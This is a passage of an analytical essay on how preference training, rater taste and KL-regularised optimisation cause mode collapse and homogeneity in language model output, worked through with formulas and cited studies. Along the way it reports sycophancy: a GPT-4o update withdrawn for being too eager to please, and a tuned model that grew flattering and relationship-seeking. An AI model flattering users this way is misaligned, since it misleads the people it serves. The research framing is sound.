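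Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Ideal Quote?*, tried to hold fit constant. They built a system that recommends quotations for a passage. It favours quotations whose key words become harder to predict in that context, but marks down very obscure ones. In one experiment, 100 judges saw short passages, each with two suitable quotations, one from this system and one from an older system designed mainly to match the passage's meaning. The judges said which they would use if they were the author. They preferred the new system's quotation, which was usually more novel, in 78% of 600 comparisons and the older system's in 17%. They had no preference in the rest.

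A second experiment with the same judges came closer to testing for a peak. The judges chose one of three quotations to fill a gap in a passage. They chose a fitting cliché 18% of the time, an unexpected but fitting quotation 67% of the time, and a surprising but slightly forced one 15% of the time. Plotted against novelty, these shares form an inverted U. But the researchers chose the third quotation to fit badly, so it may have lost for that reason. A fourth quotation, as surprising as the third but apt, would have shown whether novelty itself lowered its share.

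Their questionnaire, which 964 people completed, suggests that it was not. When respondents ranked three kinds of apt quotation, they preferred both the somewhat original and the clearly original kinds to the common one. But when they were asked to choose between an apt cliché and a novel but forced quotation, 62% leaned towards the cliché and 12% towards the novel one.

Respondents' preferences also varied by task. On a scale from 1 (safe quotations) to 5 (novel ones), they averaged 4.4 for fiction, 3.3 for internal emails and 2.0 for medical information. Respondents were describing hypothetical writing, but their answers match the ordinary expectation that clarity matters more than novelty in a medical leaflet.

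The people in these experiments were choosing for their own writing, which may have made them favor novelty more. Essayists who avoid a worn-out quotation are partly presenting themselves to readers, so Brewer's need for differentiation could be influencing their choice. Raters who compare two chatbot answers aren't presenting themselves through either one.

### How one taste can produce both patterns

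Some of the disagreement may come from the answers available and not from the raters. Suppose a rater likes novelty, and each standard deviation of it adds 0.3 to an answer's reward. Suppose also that unusual model answers tend to be less clear or fit the prompt less well, which lowers the reward by 0.5. The net effect is −0.2, so the rater picks the more typical answer 55% of the time. If a researcher selects answers that all fit equally well, that penalty disappears, and the same rater with the same taste for novelty picks the more novel answer 57% of the time.

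This resembles Zuckerman's account of screening before choosing. It would explain why typical answers win in HelpSteer, while unexpected quotations win once the researchers remove those that don't fit. It could also produce an inverted U if a little novelty barely reduced fit and a lot of novelty reduced it sharply. The peak would then depend on the task and on how well the model handles unusual ideas. Nobody has tested this account on the raters whose choices train models.

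A reward model learns from the pairs of answers that raters see. If the unusual answer in those pairs is usually the worse one, the model can learn to score typical answers higher, even when raters would have welcomed an unusual answer that suited the prompt.

The evidence therefore suggests that raters' taste for novelty varies with the person and the task, rather than generally favouring a moderate amount. General ratings of helpfulness tend to favour typical text, though we don't know how much of this tendency would remain after controlling for clarity, length and style. Expert readers and people choosing quotations seem to reward novelty that is also appropriate. No study has shown that raters reward moderate novelty more than both lower and higher levels when quality is held constant, so the second premise remains unproven.

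A preference among raters for typical text would help explain answers such as oak and the river, and Zhang and colleagues derive mode collapse from it. It explains "serendipity" and "nuanced" less well, because the base models in these studies seldom or never used those words. Raters may have taken such words as signs of good writing, but the experiments on overused words provide only weak evidence for that.

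## How raters differ from a market audience

The third premise holds only if legitimacy and crowding both affect how people rate AI text, as they affect success in a market. Whether both do depends partly on raters' taste, but mostly on what raters can see during the task.

### Who supplies the preferences

Many raters are paid contractors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Two outside firms recruited them. Raters needed a relevant degree to rate science answers and software engineering experience to rate code.

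For each task, raters saw a prompt, often with the earlier conversation, and two answers from different models. They scored both answers on five criteria, then said which was better and by how much. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a chatbot. They also had to justify each answer's helpfulness score without mentioning the other answer.

Three to five people judged every pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those differed too much, because the task was then probably too subjective or someone had missed something important. This makes the data cleaner but also removes some pairs on which tastes differ. If raters split sharply over an unusual answer, the reward model may never train on that disagreement.

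Ordinary users supply preferences too. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside rewards for things like correctness and safety. Someone who presses thumbs-up usually sees only one answer. In *compar:IA* (2026), Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe a French government website where unpaid visitors type any prompt they like, read two anonymous answers side by side and vote for one. Visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and developers can use the votes for preference training.

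AI judges, like the GPT-4 that labelled UltraFeedback, are cheaper than either group. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. This is nearly the opposite of crowding, because resembling existing AI text raises an answer's score. A judge model also has no memory of earlier comparisons unless someone puts earlier answers into its prompt.

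AI judges are also poor substitutes for particular people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models and had GPT-4o simulate each person in the same experiment. The simulated raters reproduced the overall ranking of the models but often missed what the individual preferred. They were also much more alike than the real raters and more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. Wang and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025.

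### What the rating task leaves out

The rating task preserves legitimacy well because a rater can judge whether an answer fits its category by reading that answer alone. NVIDIA's raters, for example, had to check whether code followed established styles and penalise answers in the wrong language.

Crowding is harder to preserve because it depends on other answers. Let q be how good an answer seems on its own, n the number of similar answers the rater has already seen, and c the appeal it loses for each of them. The difference in reward between answers A and B is then

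r_A − r_B = (q_A − q_B) − c(n_A − n_B)

Crowding affects the result only if the rater has seen many more answers like A than like B. If the rater has seen nothing like either answer, both values of n are zero and the last term disappears. It also disappears when both answers are river metaphors, because the rater is equally tired of both. The rater still has to choose one, and training then makes that metaphor more likely.

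Crowding, as Deephouse described it, involves competition for customers as well as boredom. Similar firms have to share customers, just as similar plumbers in one town have to share the available jobs. Similar answers in a rating task don't have to divide raters' choices in this way. If a thousand raters each see a river metaphor next to a clumsy alternative, all of them can choose the river metaphor, and the thousandth choice counts as much as the first.

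Showing more answers at once would restore some of this competition. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer any river metaphor to a thief metaphor, and the other 40 prefer the thief. If raters compare two metaphors at a time, either of two river metaphors beats the thief 60 to 40. If they see all three together and the 60 split evenly between the two rivers, each river gets 30 votes and the thief wins with 40. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, suggests that something similar might happen on LMArena if visitors chose among several chatbots instead of two. Similar high-quality chatbots would split the vote, so a weaker but distinctive one could rank highly.

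Raters can reward an unusual answer only if they see one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four answers, the most that raters usually see, from 21 models and looked for differences in values, such as whether advice to a grieving person was religious or secular. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, even though many people in their survey of 15,000 preferred such answers. When they asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Values are not the same as novelty, but the same limit applies to both.

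### Whether raters' memories can replace the missing rivals

The best reply is that many raters already use chatbots and may be tired of certain phrases before they see the first pair. The reactions to "delve" may be an example. In the equation above, n would then include everything the rater has read, not just the answers on the screen, so crowding could influence even a choice between two answers.

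This is plausible for habits that appear in answers to many different prompts, because anyone who uses a chatbot for a month will see the same adjectives and opening compliments dozens of times. It is much less plausible for answers specific to one prompt. A person asks for a metaphor about time at most once or twice, and has no reason to know that most models would produce "river".

Raters gain little of this experience from rating. The released NVIDIA comparisons average roughly 20 to 30 judgements per rater, spread across different prompts. Some raters will have judged far more, but even they would seldom see the same prompt repeatedly. For raters to notice how many answers use the river, a developer would have to show them fifty answers to the same prompt or tell them how common each answer was.

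Timing limits the reply further. NVIDIA's answers came from models that were popular in August 2024. Raters who were already tired of a phrase could push later models away from it, but they could not yet be tired of one that only later models would overuse.

Because raters remember other texts, a little crowding remains, mostly in style. The rating task greatly weakens crowding, one of Haans's two forces, but keeps the other. If raters' approval peaks at moderate distinctiveness, the peak therefore needs another cause, such as a liking for mild surprise in a single text.

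### When producers earn more for rare answers

Raghavan's game-theoretic model puts crowding back in, which makes it a useful comparison. Several players use AI tools to produce answers. Each answer has a value, and players who give the same answer get less for it:

payoff = value of the answer / (number of players who gave it)^γ

The exponent γ sets the strength of competition. If γ is 1, players share the value equally, and if it is very large, duplicates earn almost nothing. Raghavan assumes that players can make their tool's answers more or less varied but can't change the order in which it ranks them. A player can therefore give the tool's second choice more often, though never more often than its first.

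With γ = 1, two players each choose between an answer worth 3 and an answer worth 2. A player alone would always give the answer worth 3. If both players do that, each gets 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching. If one player gives the better answer with probability p, then for the other player that answer is worth 3(1 − p/2) on average and the worse answer is worth 1 + p. These are equal when p = 0.8, so in equilibrium each player gives the better answer 80% of the time and earns 1.8 on average. Each would earn 1.9 if both gave it only 60% of the time, but then either could gain by giving it more often.

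Raghavan proves that the pattern is general. Answers become more varied as γ or the number of players increases, but never more varied than is best for the group. Rating a single answer corresponds to γ = 0, where an answer keeps its full value no matter how many others give it, so the best strategy is to give the top answer every time.

The model also shows why a tool can do very well when tested alone but badly in competition. Suppose tool A always gives the same correct answer, while tool B chooses evenly among ten answers, seven of them correct. With one player, A scores 1 and B averages 0.7. If five players use the same tool and share the value of duplicate answers, each scores 0.2 with A but about 0.57 on average with B, because players using B seldom give the same answer.

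Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a party game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Six small open models played 25 rounds, with prompts such as a fish beginning with S, and a seventh model judged whether their answers were valid. Players could adjust only the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random. In the main tests, players who gave the same answer shared the point instead of losing it.

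With one player, Llama 3.1 8B was best, giving a valid answer 92% of the time compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama. At high temperatures, much of Llama's extra variety came from wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 could produce more distinct correct ones. When players could also choose between the two models, a lone player chose Llama and most players in larger groups chose Phi-3.5.

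Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive tuning may have improved its first choice but worsened the others, but did not test the base models, so the cause is uncertain. Some of the variety is also artificial, because spelling variants such as "swordfish" and "sword fish" counted as different answers. The reversal still shows that a score for single answers can miss something that matters to a group of users.

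Raghavan concludes that homogeneity is unlikely to last in competitive markets, because people will look for tools that set them apart. Whether they do depends on how much they lose when others get the same answer. In one of Raghavan's examples, teachers use AI to write homework problems, and it doesn't matter that their problems are similar until somebody publishes the solutions. Similarity is also harmless in much everyday chatbot use. Someone who puts a river metaphor in a birthday card loses nothing if a stranger uses the same one, and so has no reason to complain to the developer.

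Switching tools also helps less if the alternatives give similar answers. Raghavan found that the six models ranked answers quite differently, while rewording the prompt changed a model's ranking much less. Parikh's larger census, however, found strong agreement on first choices. Models could share a favourite answer and still differ in their less common ones, but a user would benefit only by reaching those.

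### Better stories and a narrower collection

An experiment with short stories shows how judgements of single works can miss a loss of variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some writers worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each read and rated six stories, one at a time, without knowing that some writers could use AI.

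Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone, and readers enjoyed them more. Usefulness meant suitability for the intended readers and for publication. The benefit went mostly to writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test.

But the stories also became more alike, partly because writers stayed close to the ideas they received. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's average similarity to the others in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These changes are small, but scores for the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points.

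Readers could find each story more novel while the collection lost variety because readers compare a story with what they have read before, whereas the similarity score is based on other stories from the same experiment. Each reader saw only two stories on each topic, so a plot that GPT-4 had suggested to many writers could still seem fresh. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but stories become less distinctive when everyone uses it.

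The loss may depend on how writers get their ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with plots from ten AI personas, and suggests that the problem may come from giving everyone the same version of a tool. Diversity also changed over repeated rounds in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025). People rated stories from AI-only networks the most creative. Those stories began as the most diverse but became more alike, while stories from mixed networks of people and AI became more varied and were eventually more diverse than the AI-only stories.

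Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, estimated the crowding directly by comparing answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human answers to matched tasks. The tasks were writing very short stories, writing slogans for a smartphone, and thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. In all nine combinations of model and task, the model's answers were more alike than the human ones. The size of the gap depended on the measure. GPT-5.4's slogans had 18% of the human diversity when Azad and Baten compared meanings, and 37% when they compared words. When they counted how often two proposed uses expressed the same idea, the three models had 72% to 94% of the human diversity.

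They then modelled what this could cost a user. Let Δ be the average similarity between two model answers minus the average between two human answers, X the number of other people using the model, and v the value of being distinctive. The expected loss is

loss = v(1 − exp(−XΔ))

For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ is 0.331, so a marketer loses 28% of the value of being distinctive with one other user and 96% with ten. These figures depend heavily on the formula, which treats every additional user as an independent chance of a damaging overlap. Azad and Baten did not measure how much anyone minds a similar slogan. But the loss grows with the number of other users, and a rater comparing two slogans doesn't know that number.

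### Appeal that fades with repetition

Ratings also usually come from a single occasion, whereas a market audience can tire of something and stop buying it. The best experiment on this difference concerns a chatbot's warmth, not the novelty of its text. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

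They made five versions of the model by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and did none of these things. Each participant used one version throughout and rated it after every conversation.

Participants found moderately warm versions the most engaging and likeable, and the warmest version put people off. A moderate amount of warmth can be pleasant without being moderately novel, so this inverted U isn't necessarily the one that optimal distinctiveness predicts. Each person also tried only one version, so the curve compares different people and can't show whether any individual would prefer a moderately warm version.

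In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because people had grown a little tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Ratings from the first day would have greatly overstated the lasting advantage of warmth.

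Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were about the same for warm and cold versions, and the comparison stayed stable over the month. The experiment provides no evidence that novelty works like warmth, but if it does, ratings of how engaging an answer is should soon go out of date, while ratings of its usefulness should last longer.

Training can strengthen traits that appeal at first. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tuned a smaller Llama model on ratings from an earlier study and found that it became more flattering, more relationship-seeking and more verbose. People from that earlier study returned for a session of about 52 minutes and preferred the tuned model to the original. OpenAI's 2025 update had a similar problem on a much larger scale. The small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released it on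 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. This shows how a favourable short test can mislead a developer, though it doesn't show that the same users changed their minds.

### A fixed reward and a moving target

These results suggest a dynamic version of the theory, in which raters reward an answer while it is fresh and training then makes it stale. This may have happened with the name Elara. The reward stays the same until somebody changes it or collects new ratings.

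Suppose readers like moderate novelty. Let x be how distinctive a phrase seems to them, from 0 to 1, and let its appeal be 1 − 4(x − 0.5)². The table shows two phrases from the time of rating until after a model has made phrase A common.

| Phrase | Distinctiveness when rated | Learned reward | Distinctiveness later | Appeal later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.84 |

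Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned rewards predict that 59% of people will choose A, but by the later date only 38% would choose it. The reward model was accurate when it was trained, but training against it now pushes the language model towards the phrase that readers like less.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, whose models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company writes that a single "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming". After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to score answers containing the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

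The habit then spread to conversations that did not use the personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because developers reused model-written answers as examples for later training. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the creatures in Codex, its coding tool.

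The goblin case shows that a reward can keep scoring a charming detail highly after it has become tiresome, and that developers can revise the reward once they notice. It is weaker evidence about raters' taste, since OpenAI designed the reward to encourage a playful style and doesn't say that raters chose goblins because they were moderately novel.

Researchers could test the dynamic version by showing old pairs of answers to new raters, half of whom use chatbots heavily and half of whom hardly use them. If it is right, answers that models have since made common should lose support among the heavy users but keep it among the others. If both groups still choose these answers as often as the original raters did, growing familiarity has not made them stale.

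Even if the prediction holds, it better explains why readers tire of a repeated answer than why the model repeats it so often. It also doesn't explain the river, which was familiar from the start. Newer ratings alone would not restore variety. They would lower the reward for phrase A, but if training then made phrase B just as common, readers would tire of that too.

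## How a rating preference narrows what a model writes

The fourth premise is that training on a preference for moderate novelty narrows what a model writes. We can test this without knowing what raters like, because the usual training objective, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. For any reward we choose, the solution gives the probability of each answer from a perfectly trained model.

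### The distribution that training aims for

Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of

r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Since r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), the two terms merge into

−β × log(p(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

The product p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

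p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β × log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). Training can't change Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible tuned model is p\*. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give this proof in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and credit the formula to the paper that introduced DPO.

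In the earlier example of two jokes, the starting model wrote each one half the time, and the atoms joke's reward was 0.2 higher. With β at 0.05, the formula multiplies the odds of the atoms joke by exp(4), or about 55. A perfectly trained model would write it 98% of the time.

Real training stops early and can reinforce only the answers that the model writes during training, so real models may not reach the target p\*. The target also doesn't have to be narrow, since whether variety falls depends on the reward, the starting probabilities and β. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that is positive for answers the starting model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. With that reward, the best tuned model reproduces the desired mixture of answers exactly.

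### A reward for typical text

Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true usefulness plus α times the log-likelihood of the answer. If the starting model supplies that likelihood, the typicality part contributes a factor of exp(α × log p₀(y) / β), which is p₀(y) to the power α/β. The target becomes

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness / β)

Among equally useful answers, training changes the relative probabilities only by raising them to a power. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was eight times as probable as another becomes 64 times as probable. The ranking stays the same but the gaps widen, much as they do when a user lowers the temperature. Zhang and colleagues call typicality a tie-breaker because it decides between equally good answers. Requests for jokes and stories have many such answers, so typicality should matter more for them than for arithmetic.

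The weight of 0.57 measured in HelpSteer can't be inserted directly into the formula, because the formula uses the log-likelihood of a whole answer and the test used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.00285 on the whole. With β at 0.05, that gives an exponent of 1.06. Inserting 0.57 directly would give 12.4, and almost any choice would collapse. Even an exponent of 1.06 can have a large effect, because long answers differ enormously in likelihood. If the tokens in one answer are on average 1.8 times as probable as those in another, the typicality reward multiplies the odds in favor of the first answer by about 800.

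Another mismatch is that developers usually start preference training from a model that has already had SFT, while Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. The two sets of probabilities then don't combine into a single power, and the favoured answer is a compromise between what is likely under the SFT model and what is likely under the base model. So the formula shows the direction of the effect, but we can't use it to calculate the size in any real chatbot.

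### Forty-one answers

A small example shows how a taste for moderate novelty works differently. Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor for time and has 41 equally useful answers. Let d be an answer's distance from the most typical one, the river, which is at d = 0. The starting model gives the river with probability 40%, five answers at d = 1 with probability 5% each, and the other 35 answers with probability 1% each. Its effective number of answers is 15.3.

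One reward favours typical text, with α equal to β. The other is −(d − 2)², an inverted U that peaks at a distance of d = 2, with β set to 0.25. The table shows the total share of answers at each distance.

| Distance | Number of answers | Starting model | Typicality reward | Moderate-novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 90.9% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 1.1% | 96.9% |
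| 3 | 10 | 10% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 5% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| Effective number of answers | | 15.3 | 1.7 | 22.6 |
| Chance that two answers match | | 18% | 83% | 5% |

Tuning on the typicality reward puts 91% of the probability on the river. Tuning on the moderate-novelty reward leaves the river with almost none and puts 97% on the twenty answers at d = 2, which keep equal shares because they all earn the same reward. Although the model tuned for moderate novelty strongly favors answers that are unusual to that degree, its effective number of answers rises from 15.3 to 22.6.

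Weakening the KL penalty increases the difference between the two rewards' effects. As β approaches zero with α fixed, the model is left with a single answer under the typicality reward and twenty under the moderate-novelty reward. However strongly raters prefer d = 2, that preference rewards every answer at d = 2 equally.

The last row of the table applies to homogeneity as well as mode collapse. Suppose two companies start with the same probabilities and train on ratings from people with the same taste. If the raters prefer typical text, the two models give the same metaphor 83% of the time. If the raters prefer moderate novelty, the models match only 5% of the time, less often than before training.

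The result depends on how many moderately novel answers there are, and a defender of the explanation could object that the example has unusually many. If the inverted U peaked at d = 1, where there are only five answers, the effective number would fall to 6.0. With a peak at d = 3, it would be 12.5. But to produce anything like the observed concentration on the river, the peak would have to fall where there is only one answer. That would be natural if the peak were at the most typical answer, since there is by definition only one, but there are usually many moderately unusual answers. For example, someone who wants a slightly less obvious tree than an oak can choose a hornbeam, an alder, a larch or a rowan.

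The fourth premise therefore fails in its simplest form. Raters who valued only moderate novelty would not cause collapse, because they would like many answers equally. For the explanation to work, something else must select one of those answers.

### Small differences and a weak penalty

Real answers almost never earn exactly equal rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how little difference it takes to select one. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

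log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (difference in reward) / β

An answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that start out equally probable but differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The optimal solution to the objective then has almost no variety, so better optimisation would make the model narrower.

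We can apply this to the twenty answers at d = 2, ignoring the few at other distances. Suppose one of the twenty gets 0.1 more reward than the other nineteen, perhaps because its rhythm is slightly better.

| β | Share of the slightly better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

In pairwise choices, a reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer the better answer. Even a preference that weak can produce almost complete collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, but β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

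A taste for moderate novelty could therefore still be part of the explanation, since it would determine the region in which the model's answers lie. But small differences in quality would determine which answer in that region the model favors. These differences would cause the narrowing, and would do so even if raters had no opinion about novelty.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a reward that did not depend on anyone's taste. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward when correctly formatted. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of these runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to give. When they instead raised the reward for whichever answer the starting model was less likely to give, by just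 enough to offset the difference in likelihood, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

Their test with creative prompts produced a much smaller effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model, on conversations from WildChat, using a reward model to score its answers. On a separate set of prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. With standard errors of about 0.25, neither change is distinguishable from chance. The answers became somewhat more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. As a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B may have lost much of its variety before this training began, and the training may have stopped far from p\*. Either way, the experiment shows that preference training does not always cause a dramatic collapse, even though the formula permits one.

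### Errors in the reward model

A reward model estimates raters' preferences from limited data, so it can score one answer slightly higher than another even if no rater prefers it. Training magnifies these mistakes in the same way as real differences.

Suppose raters like all twenty answers at d = 2 equally, but the reward model scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The highest of twenty such scores exceeds the next highest by about 0.046 on average. A gap of that size makes the top-scoring answer 1.6 times as probable as the second when β is 0.1, and about 100 times as probable when β is 0.01. A model trained with the lower β would give one answer almost all the time, and random error in the reward model would determine which one.

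Such accidents explain mode collapse more easily than they explain homogeneity. If two companies' reward models made independent errors, their language models would settle on the same answer out of the twenty only about one time in twenty. For the models to agree more often, the errors would have to be related. This could happen if the companies trained on the same public comparisons or relied on the same AI judge, or if their reward models began as similar language models.

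A low β can sometimes correct a reward model's errors instead of magnifying them. Xiao and colleagues point out that dividing the reward by β can compensate for scores that are too close together. If raters split 73 to 27 between two responses but the reward model predicts 52.5 to 47.5, its reward difference is 0.1 when it should be 1. Dividing by a β of 0.1 corrects this. But no choice of β can fix rewards that rank the responses in the wrong order.

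### When raters disagree

Training can also turn a divided set of raters into a nearly unanimous model. Slocum and colleagues show that for two answers, the odds after training with RLHF or DPO are

starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are the share who prefer the first answer divided by the share who prefer the second. If 80% prefer the first, the odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, so a model that began with no preference gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 raters preferred the river metaphor to the thief metaphor, the same model would use the river 98% of the time.

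Slocum and colleagues apply the point to synonyms. If people have no strong preference between two words, raters will split almost evenly between them, and a model that reflected those choices would use both. But the optimally tuned model would use one of them nearly all the time if β were low enough. With a 51–49 split, it would use the favoured word 60% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.01.

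In the earlier example of people comparing grey patterns, the simplest pattern beat each of the others by two to one. If two-thirds of text raters always chose the more typical answer, training with β at 0.1 would turn those two-to-one odds into 1,024 to 1. The model would almost always give the more typical answer, as if all the raters preferred it, even though a third preferred the less typical one.

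Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their main explanation is an imbalance in the starting model, which can have this effect even when β isn't small. Suppose β is 1, so training doesn't magnify the raters' odds. If the starting model chooses the river over the thief 99 times in 100, and 60% of raters prefer the thief, the tuned model still chooses the river more than 98% of the time. A perfect reward model would not correct this, because the KL penalty preserves the starting model's imbalance.

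Xiao and colleagues checked how common such imbalances are by generating pairs of answers with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models often gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward models' predictions were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. If so, the figures exaggerate the imbalance between ideas. A model may write about rivers far more often than thieves, yet give a long river metaphor a much lower probability than a short thief metaphor, because the probability of the river idea is split among thousands of possible wordings.

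Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes appropriate. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If two answers differ in accuracy and a few raters misread the question, the model should follow the majority. Amplification is harmful when the minority has different tastes and training treats that difference as noise.

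### How tied answers can drift apart

Under the formula for p\*, training should preserve the starting odds of two answers that earn exactly the same reward. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with 1 and 2, nearly every run ended with one answer. This may be partly because of how training moves towards its target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine training that simply maximises the average reward. They define an answer's advantage, a, as its reward minus the model's current average. In an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

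p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Training weights each answer's advantage by how often the model already gives that answer. If two good answers have the same advantage, the more common one gains probability faster, so its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues call the result outcome-level mode collapse, where an outcome can be a final answer that the model may reach by many routes.

For example, suppose a model gives two correct answers 20% and 10% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 70%. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the wrong answer earns 0. The rule predicts that by the time the model is right 99% of the time, it gives the first correct answer 92% of the time and the second 7%. The ratio between them starts at 2 to 1 and rises to 14 to 1, even though both earn the same reward.

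If every possible answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they argue that this collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. The drift occurs only while some worse answers keep the average reward below that of the good ones, and it slows as those worse answers disappear. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards their starting value. Sinha and colleagues accept that it opposes the collapse but stress that developers have to tune it carefully.

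In one experiment, a program moved through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to the first end point and seven to the second. The program found both early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time. Similarly, a language model might favor an idea it can express in many ways over one it can express in only a few.

Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, on puzzles with several valid solutions, such as finding every causal diagram consistent with some data. Each valid solution earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. After ordinary training with a KL penalty, the model's answers covered 16% of the valid solutions for causal diagrams, 32% for three-dimensional structures and 10% for logical expressions. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the solution appeared in the current batch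 of answers, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. They give no coverage figures for the model before training, so the results don't show how much variety ordinary training removed.

Dividing by frequency is the same as using Raghavan's payoff with γ = 1, in which players who give the same answer share its value. This adds crowding, which is largely missing when a rater judges two answers. The reward still doesn't favor novelty itself, since a valid solution is worth the same whether it is ordinary or strange. Competition among its answers can therefore make a model's output more varied without any change in what raters find appealing.

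### Whether the KL penalty protects variety

Papers disagree about what the penalty does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it prevents mode collapse, because p\* gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could produce. The claim about p\* is mathematically correct, but an answer with one chance in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice, so a model can give every answer some probability and still tell the same joke every time.

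Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, which discourages both a loss of variety and the use of text to which the starting model assigns a low probability. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn new behaviour therefore also weakens the protection for variety.

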